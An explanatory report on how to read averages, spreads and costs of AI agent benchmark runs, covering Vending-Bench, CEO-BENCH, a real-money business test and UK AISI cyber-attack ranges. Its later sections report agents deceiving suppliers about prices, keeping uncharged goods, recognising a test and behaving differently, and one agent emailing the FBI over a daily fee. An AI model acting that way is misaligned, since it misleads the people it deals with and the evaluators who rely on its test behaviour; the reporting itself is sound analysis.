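# Cost and variance of frontier AI agents on long tasks: comparing average, range and price across model families

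## Runs, spread and price: the terms needed

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in many steps: it calls a tool, such as a web browser or a command line, reads what comes back, and goes on from there. When someone gives the same agent the same long task several times, the results differ, and so do the bills. Suppose an accountant plants 100 errors in a copy of a company's books and asks an agent to find them, then makes the same request four more times, each time with a clean copy:

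| Run | Errors found | Bill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | $5.20 |
| 2 | 76 | $6.40 |
| 3 | 50 | $9.80 |
| 4 | 62 | $4.10 |
| 5 | 54 | $4.50 |

The numbers are invented, and most of the arithmetic below uses them. The best attempt found 50% more errors than the worst and cost about a third less. An accountant who had tried the agent only once could have concluded that it was a bargain or a waste of money, depending on the attempt.

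Each row is a run, meaning one complete attempt by one agent at one task. A harness, which some researchers call a scaffold, is the software that supplies the model's tools, prompts and memory. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) defines an agent as a model paired with a scaffold, so the same model in a different harness counts as a different agent.

The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it acts. *GPT-6 Astra*, the reference page for one of OpenAI's strongest models, lists five levels from low to max. The token budget is the most text a run may use. A token is the unit in which providers count and bill that text, and Anthropic's *Pricing*, the price list for the Claude models, puts it at roughly three-quarters of an English word. The harness stops a run that hits its budget, even if it is unfinished, so a budget limits the cost of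 the most expensive runs and may also lower some scores. The model, harness, effort setting and token budget together make up a configuration. A score or a bill strictly belongs to the whole configuration, even when a headline names only the model.

### Why identical requests diverge

A language model produces one token at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The probability of token *i* is exp(zᵢ/T) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ/T) over all tokens, where zᵢ is the score of token *i* and T is a setting called temperature. The software then usually draws the next token at random according to those probabilities.

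*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a toy customer-service agent with four possible next moves. Looking up the order scores 2.5, escalating the case 1.35, asking a clarifying question 1.0 and denying the request −1.0. At temperature 1, these scores become probabilities of 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%, so in more than a third of runs the agent's first move is not the most likely one. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of looking up the order to 87%, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 45%.

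In a chatbot, a different draw may mean only a different wording. In an agent it can mean a different tool call, which returns different information, which then becomes part of the text the model reads before its next step. Small odds add up over a long task, too. If an agent makes 100 choices and takes the favourite option 99% of the time, only about 37% of runs will follow the favourite path from start to finish. (Many of the detours will be harmless, of course.)

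Setting the temperature to zero makes the software always take the highest-scoring token, but on most commercial services the output can still vary between runs. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering article from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the main cause to the way servers do arithmetic. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A provider's server handles many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. The scores behind one customer's reply therefore depend very slightly on how busy the server is. The effect is usually too small to notice, but when two tokens are almost tied it can swap them, and the two runs then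 continue from different text. The number and type of chips can have the same effect, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

Runs also vary because the world outside the model changes. Web pages change, databases gain rows, and a service may time out in one run and respond in the next. A tester can in principle repeat the random draws exactly by fixing the seed, which is the starting point of the algorithm that generates them. Fixing the seed doesn't keep the tool results the same, so, as Hydari and Iqbal point out, the tester has to record those results and replay them. A spread measured with replayed results leaves out a source of variation that customers using live tools will still face.

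### Average and spread

The mean of the five results is 300 ÷ 5 = 60 errors. The median, the middle value once the results are in order, is 58. The mean is higher because of one very good run. The gap is proportionally larger for the bills, which have a mean of $6.00 and a median of $5.20, because one run cost $9.80. The median better describes a typical run, but anyone planning a budget needs the mean, since multiplying it by the number of runs gives the total.

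The standard deviation measures how widely single runs scatter around their average. To calculate it, we square each result's distance from the mean (−2, +16, −10, +2 and −6) and add the squares, which gives 400. We then divide by one less than the number of runs (400 ÷ 4 = 100) and take the square root, which gives 10 errors. Statisticians divide by four instead of five because the mean comes from the same five results and so is a little too close to them.

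The standard error measures how uncertain the average is. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, here 10 ÷ √5, or about 4.5 errors. If the results follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), a 95% confidence interval extends 2.78 standard errors either side of the mean, from about 48 to 72. The multiplier is large because there are only five runs; with many runs it falls to about 1.96.

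Published tables often print a number after a "±" sign, and it helps to check what that number measures. The same five runs can be reported as "60 ± 10" (standard deviation), "60 ± 4.5" (standard error) or "60 ± 12" (confidence interval).

People often confuse the standard deviation with the standard error. If the accountant pays for 20 runs instead of five, the standard error drops to about 2.2 because the average is now better known. The standard deviation should stay near 10 because it describes how much the agent varies from run to run. The twenty-first run could still easily find 50 errors, or 70. Extra runs reveal this variability, but reducing it takes a change to the configuration, the task or the tools.

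Estimating the spread precisely also takes many runs. With five normally distributed results and a measured standard deviation of 10, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 6 to about 29. With only five runs per agent, two agents' measured standard deviations must differ greatly to support a claim that one is steadier than the other.

Many reports give the range instead, the distance from the worst run to the best. Here it is 76 − 50 = 26 errors. The range is easy to grasp, and it makes for treacherous comparisons, because it depends on how many runs the tester paid for. One more run can widen the range or leave it where it was, but can never narrow it. For normally distributed results the expected range grows like this:

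| Runs | Expected range, in standard deviations | Expected range if the standard deviation is 10 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 23 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 31 |
| 15 | 3.5 | 35 |

If one agent is run five times and an equally erratic agent is run fifteen times, the second will show a range 50% wider on average, only because more runs give more chances for an unusual result. More runs also raise the expected best result, from about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean with five runs to about 1.7 with fifteen. Comparing standard deviations avoids this problem, as does drawing many random groups of five from the fifteen runs and averaging their ranges.

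The multipliers in the table apply only if results follow a bell curve, and real results may not. An agent that usually does well but fails badly in one run out of twenty will probably look very steady over five runs. Its range will jump at the first such failure.

### Success and failure over repeated runs

Many tasks are graded only as success or failure. Suppose the accountant counts a run as a success if it finds at least 55 errors. Three of the five runs (1, 2 and 4) succeed, so the success rate is 60%.

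Three measures describe success over repeated runs. Pass@1 is the chance that a single run succeeds. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* do. If the true success rate is *p* and the runs are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ.

At a 60% success rate, pass@3 is 1 − 0.4³, about 94%, while pass^3 is 0.6³, about 22%. With five runs, the figures are 99% and 8%. Both measures describe the same agent, and which one matters depends on the job. Pass@k suits work where someone can easily check several attempts and keep a good one, such as code that comes with a reliable test, while pass^k suits work where every attempt must succeed, such as issuing refunds to customers.

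Testers don't know the true success rate and have to estimate these chances from the runs they have. Bjarnason and colleagues set out the usual method. For a task with *m* runs, of which *c* succeeded, look at every possible group of *k* runs. The share of groups made up entirely of successes estimates pass^k, and the share with at least one success estimates pass@k. In symbols, with C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*:

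pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k) and pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k).

The accountant's five runs contain ten groups of three. Only one group, runs 1, 2 and 4, is all successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 10%. Only two runs failed, so every group contains at least one success and the estimate of pass@3 is 100%. A true success rate of 60% would give 22% for pass^3 and 94% for pass@3. The method is right on average, but its estimates are very rough with only five runs of a single task. They become useful when testers average them over the many tasks of a benchmark, a standard set of test problems.

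The average success rate across tasks doesn't determine pass^3 or pass@3. If an agent always solves half the tasks in a benchmark and solves each of the others 20% of the time, its average success rate is again 60%, but pass^3 is now about 50% and pass@3 about 74%. With a 60% average, pass^3 can range from 22%, if every task is equally likely to be solved, to 60%, if the agent always solves some tasks and never solves the rest. Finding the actual value requires running the tasks repeatedly.

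A large benchmark can hide this. If an agent had a 60% chance of passing each of 500 tasks, its total score would vary between full runs with a standard deviation of only about 2.2 percentage points, even though the result on any single task would be nearly as uncertain as a coin toss.

All of this assumes that runs are independent. If the harness carries notes over from one attempt to the next, or if one outage disrupts a whole afternoon of runs, the formulas for a known success rate can be very inaccurate.

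### What a run costs

Providers publish list prices per million tokens, with separate prices for different kinds of token. OpenAI multiplies the number of tokens in each category by that category's rate and adds up the results. For an agent the sum normally has four parts:

cost per run = (fresh input × its price) + (cached input × its price) + (cache writes × their price) + (output × its price).

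Fresh input is text that the provider processes for the first time but doesn't store. Cache writes are text that the provider also stores for later steps, and cached input is stored text that the model reads again. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* that output costs most because the model generates it one token at a time, and cached input costs least because the provider reuses work it has already done.

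Output includes the reasoning a model produces before its answer. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* notes that this reasoning is hidden from the customer but still billed. A reply in the OpenAI forum thread *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted* says it is billed at the ordinary output price. If a model reasons for 3,000 tokens and then answers in 300, the customer is billed for about 3,300 output tokens.

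Here is how run 2 could have come to $6.40, using invented token counts and the list prices for GPT-6 Astra:

| Type of token | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 20,000 | $10.00 | $0.20 |
| Cached input | 2,700,000 | $1.00 | $2.70 |
| Cache writes | 160,000 | $12.50 | $2.00 |
| Output, including reasoning | 30,000 | $50.00 | $1.50 |
| Total | 2,910,000 | | $6.40 |

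Output makes up 1% of the tokens but 23% of the cost. Most of the tokens are cached input because the harness resends the growing conversation to the model at every step. This is also why costs climb over a long run. Without caching, the run would have cost $30.30.

Agents reread so much text that the discount on cached input can matter as much as the headline price, and this discount varies between models. OpenAI charges a tenth of the input price for cached text on GPT-6 Astra. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for its most capable generally available model, lists $8 for input and $0.20 for cache reads, which is a fortieth. Cached text also expires. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to store text for five minutes and twice the input price for an hour. Two runs with identical text can therefore cost different amounts if a slow tool delays one until the cache expires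 and the model has to process everything again.

Each token on a bill should be counted in only one category. OpenAI's usage records include cached tokens in total input, so these must be subtracted before applying the fresh-input price, while Anthropic's records list them separately. Prices can also change partway through a run. For GPT-6 Astra prompts over 272,000 input tokens, OpenAI doubles the input and cache rates and raises the output price to $75. Some tools have separate fees, such as Anthropic's $10 per 1,000 web searches.

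Cost per run includes everything spent on a run, whether or not it succeeds. The accountant's two failed runs accounted for $14.30 of the $30.00 total, and cost per success divides the full $30.00 by the number of successful runs.

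## A simulated vending business: average profit from five or six runs

In *Vending-Bench 2*, an AI agent runs a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a year and tries to finish with as much money as possible. The test comes from Andon Labs, a company that puts AI agents in charge of real and simulated small businesses. It is useful here because the task is very long, every model gets several runs, and the results include an error bar and a cost per run.

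The agent starts with $500. It searches the web for wholesalers, negotiates with them by email, moves deliveries from storage into the machine and sets prices. How much simulated customers buy depends on price, weather, season and day of the week. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try a bait-and-switch. Deliveries can arrive late, good suppliers can go out of business and customers can demand refunds. The location costs $2 a day, and if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row, it goes bankrupt and the run ends early. Only the bank balance on the last day counts, so unsold stock adds nothing to the score.

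A full simulated year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. A conference slide published by AI Engineer lists it at about 2,000 turns, and every other benchmark on the slide at 175 or fewer. The model can't see its whole history at once. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, an online summary, the harness trims text beyond 69,000 tokens, so the agent has to rely on notes and reminders.

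In September 2026 these were the top ten models, each with its average over five runs:

| Model | Average final balance | ± | ± as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $1,074 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | $2,094 | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | $1,181 | 11% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | $1,338 | 14% |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 | $1,604 | 18% |
| GLM-5.2 | $8,314 | $1,084 | 13% |
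| GLM-5.3 | $8,164 | $787 | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | $1,367 | 17% |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | $1,346 | 18% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $7,343 | $373 | 5% |

All ten made a good profit starting from $500, but all had plenty of room to improve. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000, about four times Astra's average, according to Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the scores.

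By mid-November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had taken first place with $16,484, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an item from the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元. The item gives no error bar for Gemini's result. Gemini's $970 lead over Astra is smaller than Astra's error bar.

### What the ± could mean

Andon Labs doesn't say what the number after the ± is, and the meaning of the ranking depends on it. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), the paper on the original benchmark by the company's founders, shows bands of one standard deviation around its averages. That suggests, but doesn't confirm, that the current table also uses standard deviations.

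To compare two averages, we need the standard error of the difference between them. When the runs are independent, the squared standard errors add:

standard error of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²).

Astra's lead over Opus 5 is $4,333. If the ± is a standard error, the standard error of that difference is √(1,074² + 2,094²), or about $2,353, and the lead is 1.8 times that. If the ± is a standard deviation, we divide each figure by √5 because each average comes from five runs. The standard error of the difference is then about $1,052, and the lead is 4.1 times that.

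With so few runs and such unequal spreads, a gap needs to be about 2.45 standard errors to reach the usual 95% level. On the first reading, Astra's lead is smaller than that, and two equally good models would produce a lead as large as Astra's about one time in nine. On the second reading, they would do so less than one time in a hundred, and Astra is almost certainly better at this task.

The same sum for some other pairs:

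| Pair | Gap | In standard errors, if ± is a standard error | In standard errors, if ± is a standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 | $4,333 | 1.8 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.7 | $245 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol | $1,317 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra | $3,839 | 1.8 | 4.0 |

Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 can't be told apart on either reading of the ±. Even if the ± is a standard deviation and the $245 gap is real, it would take about 385 runs of each model to make the gap twice its standard error. From second place to tenth, no model is clearly ahead of the one directly below it, even at the largest gap, between third and fourth. Astra is ahead of the other nine, and among those nine, models several places apart may differ.

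The ± column is weak evidence for ranking the models by how consistent their results are. The largest figure, for Opus 5, is 5.6 times the smallest, for GPT-5.6 Terra, but these are the extremes of ten models with five runs each. If all ten models' results were equally variable and followed a bell curve, the largest measured spread would still be more than 6.7 times the smallest in about one table out of twenty. The difference between Terra and Opus 5 is suggestive, and a few more runs of each would be worth having.

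### Arithmetic and geometric means

The leaderboard lets readers switch between the ordinary arithmetic mean and the geometric mean. For five runs, the geometric mean is the fifth root of the product of the balances. It is lower than the arithmetic mean unless all the balances are equal, and the gap widens as the balances spread out.

Suppose one hypothetical agent finishes its five runs with $9,000, $9,500, $10,000, $10,500 and $11,000, and another finishes with $2,000, $6,000, $10,000, $14,000 and $18,000. Both have an arithmetic mean of $10,000, but their geometric means are $9,975 and $7,873. If the second agent's worst run had ended with $20 instead of $2,000, its arithmetic mean would fall to $9,604 and its geometric mean to about $3,130. A single zero balance makes the geometric mean zero, so testers who use the geometric mean need a rule for bankrupt runs.

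Which average is right depends on what the owner does with the money. Someone who runs fifty machines at once and pools the takings should look at the arithmetic mean, since the good runs pay for the bad ones. The geometric mean suits someone who puts everything from one run into the next, because then the results multiply and one near-total loss undoes years of growth. (A single vending machine can only absorb so much capital, so this second owner is a bit hypothetical.)

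The switch also makes it possible to work out whether the ± is a standard deviation or a standard error. For moderate spreads, the arithmetic mean exceeds the geometric mean by roughly the variance (the standard deviation squared) divided by twice the arithmetic mean. Opus 5's geometric mean should therefore be near $11,000 if the ± is a standard deviation. If it is a standard error, the runs are spread more than twice as widely, and the geometric mean should be nearer $10,200.

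### Collapsed runs in the 2025 original

The first version of the benchmark shows why an average that penalizes bad runs is useful. Its runs were smaller, with at most 2,000 messages and around 25 million tokens each. The score was net worth, including unsold stock at its wholesale price. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times and reported the worst result alongside the mean.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model, averaged $2,218, but its worst run sold nothing and ended with $476, the starting $500 minus twelve days of fees. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged $907, and its worst run ended with $369. Gemini 1.5 Flash averaged $572, but four of its five runs failed within days without a sale and the fifth did well, so the average isn't representative of any run.

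Every model had runs that broke down, usually after a small misunderstanding. In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent tried to stock goods that hadn't arrived yet, concluded that the business had failed, declared it closed, and emailed the FBI to report the continuing $2 daily fee as a crime. In o3-mini's worst run, the agent began writing its tool calls as ordinary text and did nothing useful for about 1,300 messages.

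One person also played the game, once, for five hours, and finished with $844. That is more than every model had at the end of its worst run, but according to the paper the comparison is unfair because each model had five chances to do badly and the person had one. The person thought bankruptcy was very unlikely however many times they played, which is plausible but untested.

The timing of the collapses was only weakly related to when the models' memory filled up. The harness showed each model only the last 30,000 tokens of its history. For nine models, Backlund and Petersson compared the average day on which this memory filled with the average day on which sales stopped, and found a correlation of 0.167, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its memory was full, and Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before its memory filled.

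The correlation is weak evidence because it rests on nine points and depends heavily on one of them. Without Gemini 2.0 Pro, the correlation across the other eight models is about 0.81. Gemini 2.0 Pro's mean and minimum are identical to the cent, which suggests that its row comes from a single run. Even the 0.81 doesn't show that full memory causes the failures, because an agent that uses more messages per simulated day will both fill its memory and reach the message limit on an earlier day. The individual cases are more persuasive, although one benchmark can't settle why long runs collapse. Haiku failed with memory to spare, and when the researchers varied the memory of GPT-4o mini, agents with more of it did worse.

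Backlund and Petersson wrote that the benchmark would count as solved only when models combined a high net worth with low variance between runs. The newer leaderboard table replaces the minimum with a ± figure, so readers can no longer see whether a model's spread comes from ordinary variation or from one very bad run.

### Similar scores at an eighth of the price

Andon Labs also charts each model's score against its mean cost per run. It calculates the cost from the provider's input and output prices and ignores caching discounts, which cut the hypothetical bill earlier in this report from $30.30 to $6.40. The charted costs are therefore higher than what a customer with caching would pay, probably by more for some models than for others.

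Some of these costs appear in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*, which Andon Labs posted on its blog on September 24, 2026. A simulated year of vending cost $810 with GPT-6 Astra, $476 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $104 with GPT-6 Sol, another OpenAI model. Sol's average score was $14,428, or 93% of Astra's, at about an eighth of the price.

Andon Labs writes that a run averages 60 to 100 million tokens "in output", but judging by the costs, this is probably the total, nearly all of it text that the model reads. At Astra's list price of $50 per million output tokens, even 60 million would cost $3,000. At its input price of $10 per million, $810 buys 81 million tokens.

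An Astra run costs $706 more than a Sol run, and the benchmark doesn't deduct the provider's bill from the score. If we deduct it and treat the simulated earnings as real money, Astra ends the year with $14,705 and Sol with $14,324, a lead of $381 for Astra. But the post gives no error bars. If Sol's runs vary as much as Astra's, the $1,087 gap between their scores is about 1.7 standard errors if the ± is a standard deviation, and about 0.7 if it is a standard error, so Astra may not actually earn more. On these numbers, Sol is the better starting point for most people, since 46 Sol runs cost about as much as six Astra runs.

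Each cost is an average, so it doesn't show how much costs varied between runs. The average can also be low because of failed runs, since an agent that goes bankrupt early stops using tokens.

The post covers three new models, each run six times. Grok 4.7, from SpaceX's AI division, averaged $10,537 and Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235. Andon Labs notes that a Grok model had never before beaten the newest Claude Opus, and that Opus 5.5 also made less than its predecessor, Opus 5. Both statements are true of the averages, but it is less clear that the models themselves differ. If the new models' results vary about as much as those of Grok 4.6 and Opus 5 did, then even on the reading of the ± more favorable to these claims, Grok 4.7's lead over Opus 5.5 is about 1.2 standard errors and the drop from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 is about 1.5.

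A second experiment in the same post supports that caution. Andon Labs had the three models compete in four games, with their machines at the same location. Sol won three of the four and averaged $10,530. Opus 5.5 came second with $8,094 and Grok 4.7 third with $7,930. Sol had also come first when the models played alone, but Grok 4.7 had then finished ahead of Opus 5.5.

(The number of runs is itself slightly uncertain. A chart in the post gives averages of "six runs per model" and includes Astra and Opus 5, with the same averages that the leaderboard attributes to five runs. A sixth run would change little in the comparisons above.)

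### Lying, and suspecting a test

A final balance shows how much an agent made but not how. All three of the new models deceived suppliers. In one run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower prices. In another, it told a new supplier that it was already paying a discounted price it had requested but been refused, and the new supplier matched it. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for. Andon Labs reports that Astra, by contrast, never lied. Money made through deception counts towards the average like any other, so an owner who has to deal with the same suppliers again next year may not want the model with the best score per dollar.

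According to 新智元, Andon Labs found that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the simulation and recalled the paper about it, including the detail that every product has a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. The model assumed that a supplier's closure was a set-up and that a customer's complaint was a test question. It also placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and paid 40% more for the same goods. Fable 5.2 finished twelfth with $9,628, compared with $5,422 for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. Andon Labs attributed only part of the poor result to the model's caution.

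More simulated runs reduce the standard error of the results for an agent that suspects a test. However many there are, they can't show whether it would behave the same way with a real vending machine, which is what an owner wants to know.

### Best runs and real losses

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gave agents a harder business to run, a fictional software company that starts with $1 million in cash and no customers. The run lasts 500 days but ends early if cash falls below zero. The agent sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with large clients, using 34 tools and a database of 19 tables. It has to use cancellations, complaints and sales to infer how satisfied customers are and what they would pay.

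Chen and colleagues criticise Vending-Bench for using a language model to play the suppliers, because the model may reward promises that no real supplier would believe. Their simulator works almost entirely by fixed rules. It gives each part of the simulated world its own random number generator, so with the same seed, an agent's market research turns up the same customer groups in the same order, whatever else the agent does. This removes some of the luck from comparisons between runs.

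Each model ran three times, and the headline chart shows only the best run. In that chart, three models end with more than the initial $1 million: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. All three still make less than a simple rule-based program that uses no language model. A second chart shows all three runs, and even the strongest models don't make a profit consistently.

If results follow a bell curve, the best of three runs is on average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. The headline chart therefore overstates every model's typical profit, especially for models with more variable results. Like pass@3, it counts the best of three attempts, but a founder can't run a company for 500 days three times and keep only the best result. The second chart is therefore more useful for this task.

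Real money produced a stranger ranking. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, three models each thought up and launched five real businesses. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that every business received $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, web hosting and email, and that the rules forbade cold outreach and human help. After 77 hours all 15 had lost money:

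| Model | Average result | Median | Worst | Total sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | −$89 | −$64 | −$254 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | −$203 | −$134 | −$503 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | −$256 | −$273 | −$311 | 1 |

Astra ranked first without selling anything. It spent only about $65 per business on advertising, so it lost less than the other models. Every model in the table lost money on average, so an agent that left all five bank accounts untouched would have ranked above them all, with a profit of $0.

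Here the individual results are public, so anyone can calculate the error bars. Astra's lead over Fable is 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be chance. About two-thirds of that lead comes from one Fable business, Same Day Funeral Programs, which lost $503 on two sales. Astra's lead over Gemini is 3.1 standard errors and probably isn't chance, but it mostly reflects how much each model spent, because the two made only one sale between them.

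## UK government cyber tests: average, best and worst run at each level of spending

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has agents try to break into simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, without human help. It records each run's progress at every level of token use, whereas Vending-Bench 2 scores each run only by its bank balance on the last day. AISI's results therefore show what the average, best and worst runs had achieved after 10 million tokens or 100 million, so readers can see how far agents would have got on a smaller budget.

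The network AISI has reported on most is The Last Ones, which simulates a company with about 20 machines. Experts divided the attack into 32 steps, and a run's score is the number of steps it completes. The usual budget is 100 million tokens.

### Progress as a curve over tokens

On AISI's charts, each model has a line for its average and a shaded band from its worst run to its best. If sᵢ(t) is the number of steps that run *i* has completed after using *t* tokens, then with N runs

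average(t) = [s₁(t) + s₂(t) + … + s_N(t)] ÷ N,

and the band extends from the smallest sᵢ(t) to the largest. The best run at 10 million tokens may not be the best at 100 million, so the edges of the band don't trace two particular runs. A completed step stays completed, so the line and both edges can rise or stay flat but never fall, provided the same runs contribute all the way along.

AISI's March 2026 paper *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released over eighteen months. At 10 million tokens, GPT-4o averaged 1.7 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens increased progress by up to 59%. Progress rose log-linearly, with each tenfold increase in tokens adding about the same number of steps.

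Bowley's blog post *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* gives the paper's figures for Opus 4.6 at 100 million tokens: an average of 15.6 steps, a worst run of 11 and a best run of 22. The best run cost about $80 and took around ten hours. Most of this agrees with AISI's own summaries. An average of 15.6 is 59% above 9.8, which matches the largest gain in the paper's abstract, and the abstract gives 22 steps as the best single run. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cost of a 100-million-token run at roughly $85. The worst-run figure and the ten-hour duration are second-hand, from Bowley's post.

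If those figures describe ten runs, as AISI's later chart does for Opus 4.6, the range of 11 steps implies a standard deviation of about 3.6 steps and a standard error of about 1.1 steps for the average.

With ten times the token budget, Opus 4.6 completed an average of 5.8 more steps, or about 1.7 per doubling. If that trend continued, it would need about 67 billion tokens to average all 32 steps, at a cost of roughly $57,000 per run. That extrapolation is too long to be reliable, but it shows how quickly log-linear progress becomes expensive.

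Steps are also an uneven unit. The best run's 22 steps are 69% of the total, but they correspond to only about 6 of the 14 hours that the paper estimates a human expert would need, or 43%. An average in steps therefore makes a half-finished attack look closer to completion than it is. (AISI's later posts put the whole attack at 20 hours.)

### Completion counts out of ten

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete attacks. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, finished all 32 steps in 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Opus 4.6. Much of that lead came from the three finished runs, since the other seven must have averaged about 18 steps.

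A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview, which finished 6 of 10 runs, while GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. The latest official counts for this network come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, finished 1 of 10 runs, while the most capable models finished 6 and 7.

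| Model | Runs that finished | 95% confidence interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Best result in the joint assessment | 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% |

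The newer Mythos checkpoint succeeded in 6 of 10 runs and the first in 3 of 10, but chance could easily produce that gap. If the two checkpoints were equally good, any 9 of the 20 runs were equally likely to be the successful ones, which gives 167,960 possible combinations. In 62,120 of those, one checkpoint has at least three more successes than the other. Dividing the second number by the first gives the p-value for Fisher's exact test, about 0.37, so luck alone would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time.

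The newer checkpoint may well be better, since it also finished AISI's second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 runs, while the first checkpoint never finished it. But ten runs of each on The Last Ones are too few to be sure. A tester would need about 48 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between completion rates of 30% and 60%. At $85 a run, the 96 runs would cost about $8,200. Bowley puts Mythos Preview's price per token at five times that of Opus 4.6, so the actual cost would be nearer $41,000.

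Larger differences between models can be detected with fewer runs. Comparing Kimi K3's one success with the best model's seven gives a p-value of 0.02, while comparing it with six successes gives 0.06. The average number of steps uses more of the data, since it distinguishes a run that stalls at step 30 from one that stalls at step 5. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and the leading American models averaged 28.5, which is better evidence of a real difference than the completion counts.

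Testers can decide how many runs to do as results come in. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a free tool, optstop, that adds runs where the results are still uncertain and stops once an estimate is precise or stable enough. Testers still need to choose the stopping rule before they start, because adding runs until a difference looks significant produces false findings too often.

### Fifteen runs at first, five later

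The bands on AISI's April chart are based on different numbers of runs. Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each have ten runs up to 100 million tokens. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex each have 15 runs up to 10 million tokens and five beyond that. A dashed vertical line marks the change, and the caption explains it.

A range tends to widen with more runs, so the band should become about a third narrower at the dashed line, where the number of runs drops from 15 to five, even though the agent is the same on both sides. The standard deviation would have to grow by half to keep the band at its old width. A reader who skips the caption could mistake the narrowing for a sign that runs become more alike as they get longer. The bands are also harder to compare between models, because at 100 million tokens the band for Opus 4.6 covers ten runs and the band for Opus 4.5 covers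 only five.

The average can also jump at the dashed line, because only some runs continue past it. Suppose 15 runs average 8 steps at 10 million tokens, and the five that continue average 9.5. The plotted average then rises by 1.5 steps, although no agent has done any more work. If the five had averaged 7, the plotted average would have fallen, which can't happen with a fixed set of runs. AISI doesn't explain in the caption how it chose the five. If testers extend only their most promising runs, the average is too high from that point on.

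Drawing the five long runs as a separate line from the start would avoid both problems.

### Runs that hit the cap

Suppose a harness stops a run at 100 million tokens, after 20 steps. With another 50 million tokens, the run might have finished, or it might have made no further progress. Its score and cost are therefore only lower limits on what they would have been without the cap.

According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model tested could complete The Last Ones on fewer than 30 million tokens. With a cap of 10 million, every model in the table above would have scored 0 out of 10.

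The results can depend heavily on the cap. In an invented example, an agent makes ten runs at a flat price of 85 cents per million tokens. Three runs finish, after 30, 50 and 90 million tokens, and the other seven would never finish.

| Cap, in millions of tokens | Runs that finish | Mean cost per run | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 of 10 | $17 | no successes |
| 30 | 1 of 10 | $26 | $255 |
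| 50 | 2 of 10 | $41 | $204 |
| 90 | 3 of 10 | $68 | $227 |
| 120 | 3 of 10 | $86 | $286 |

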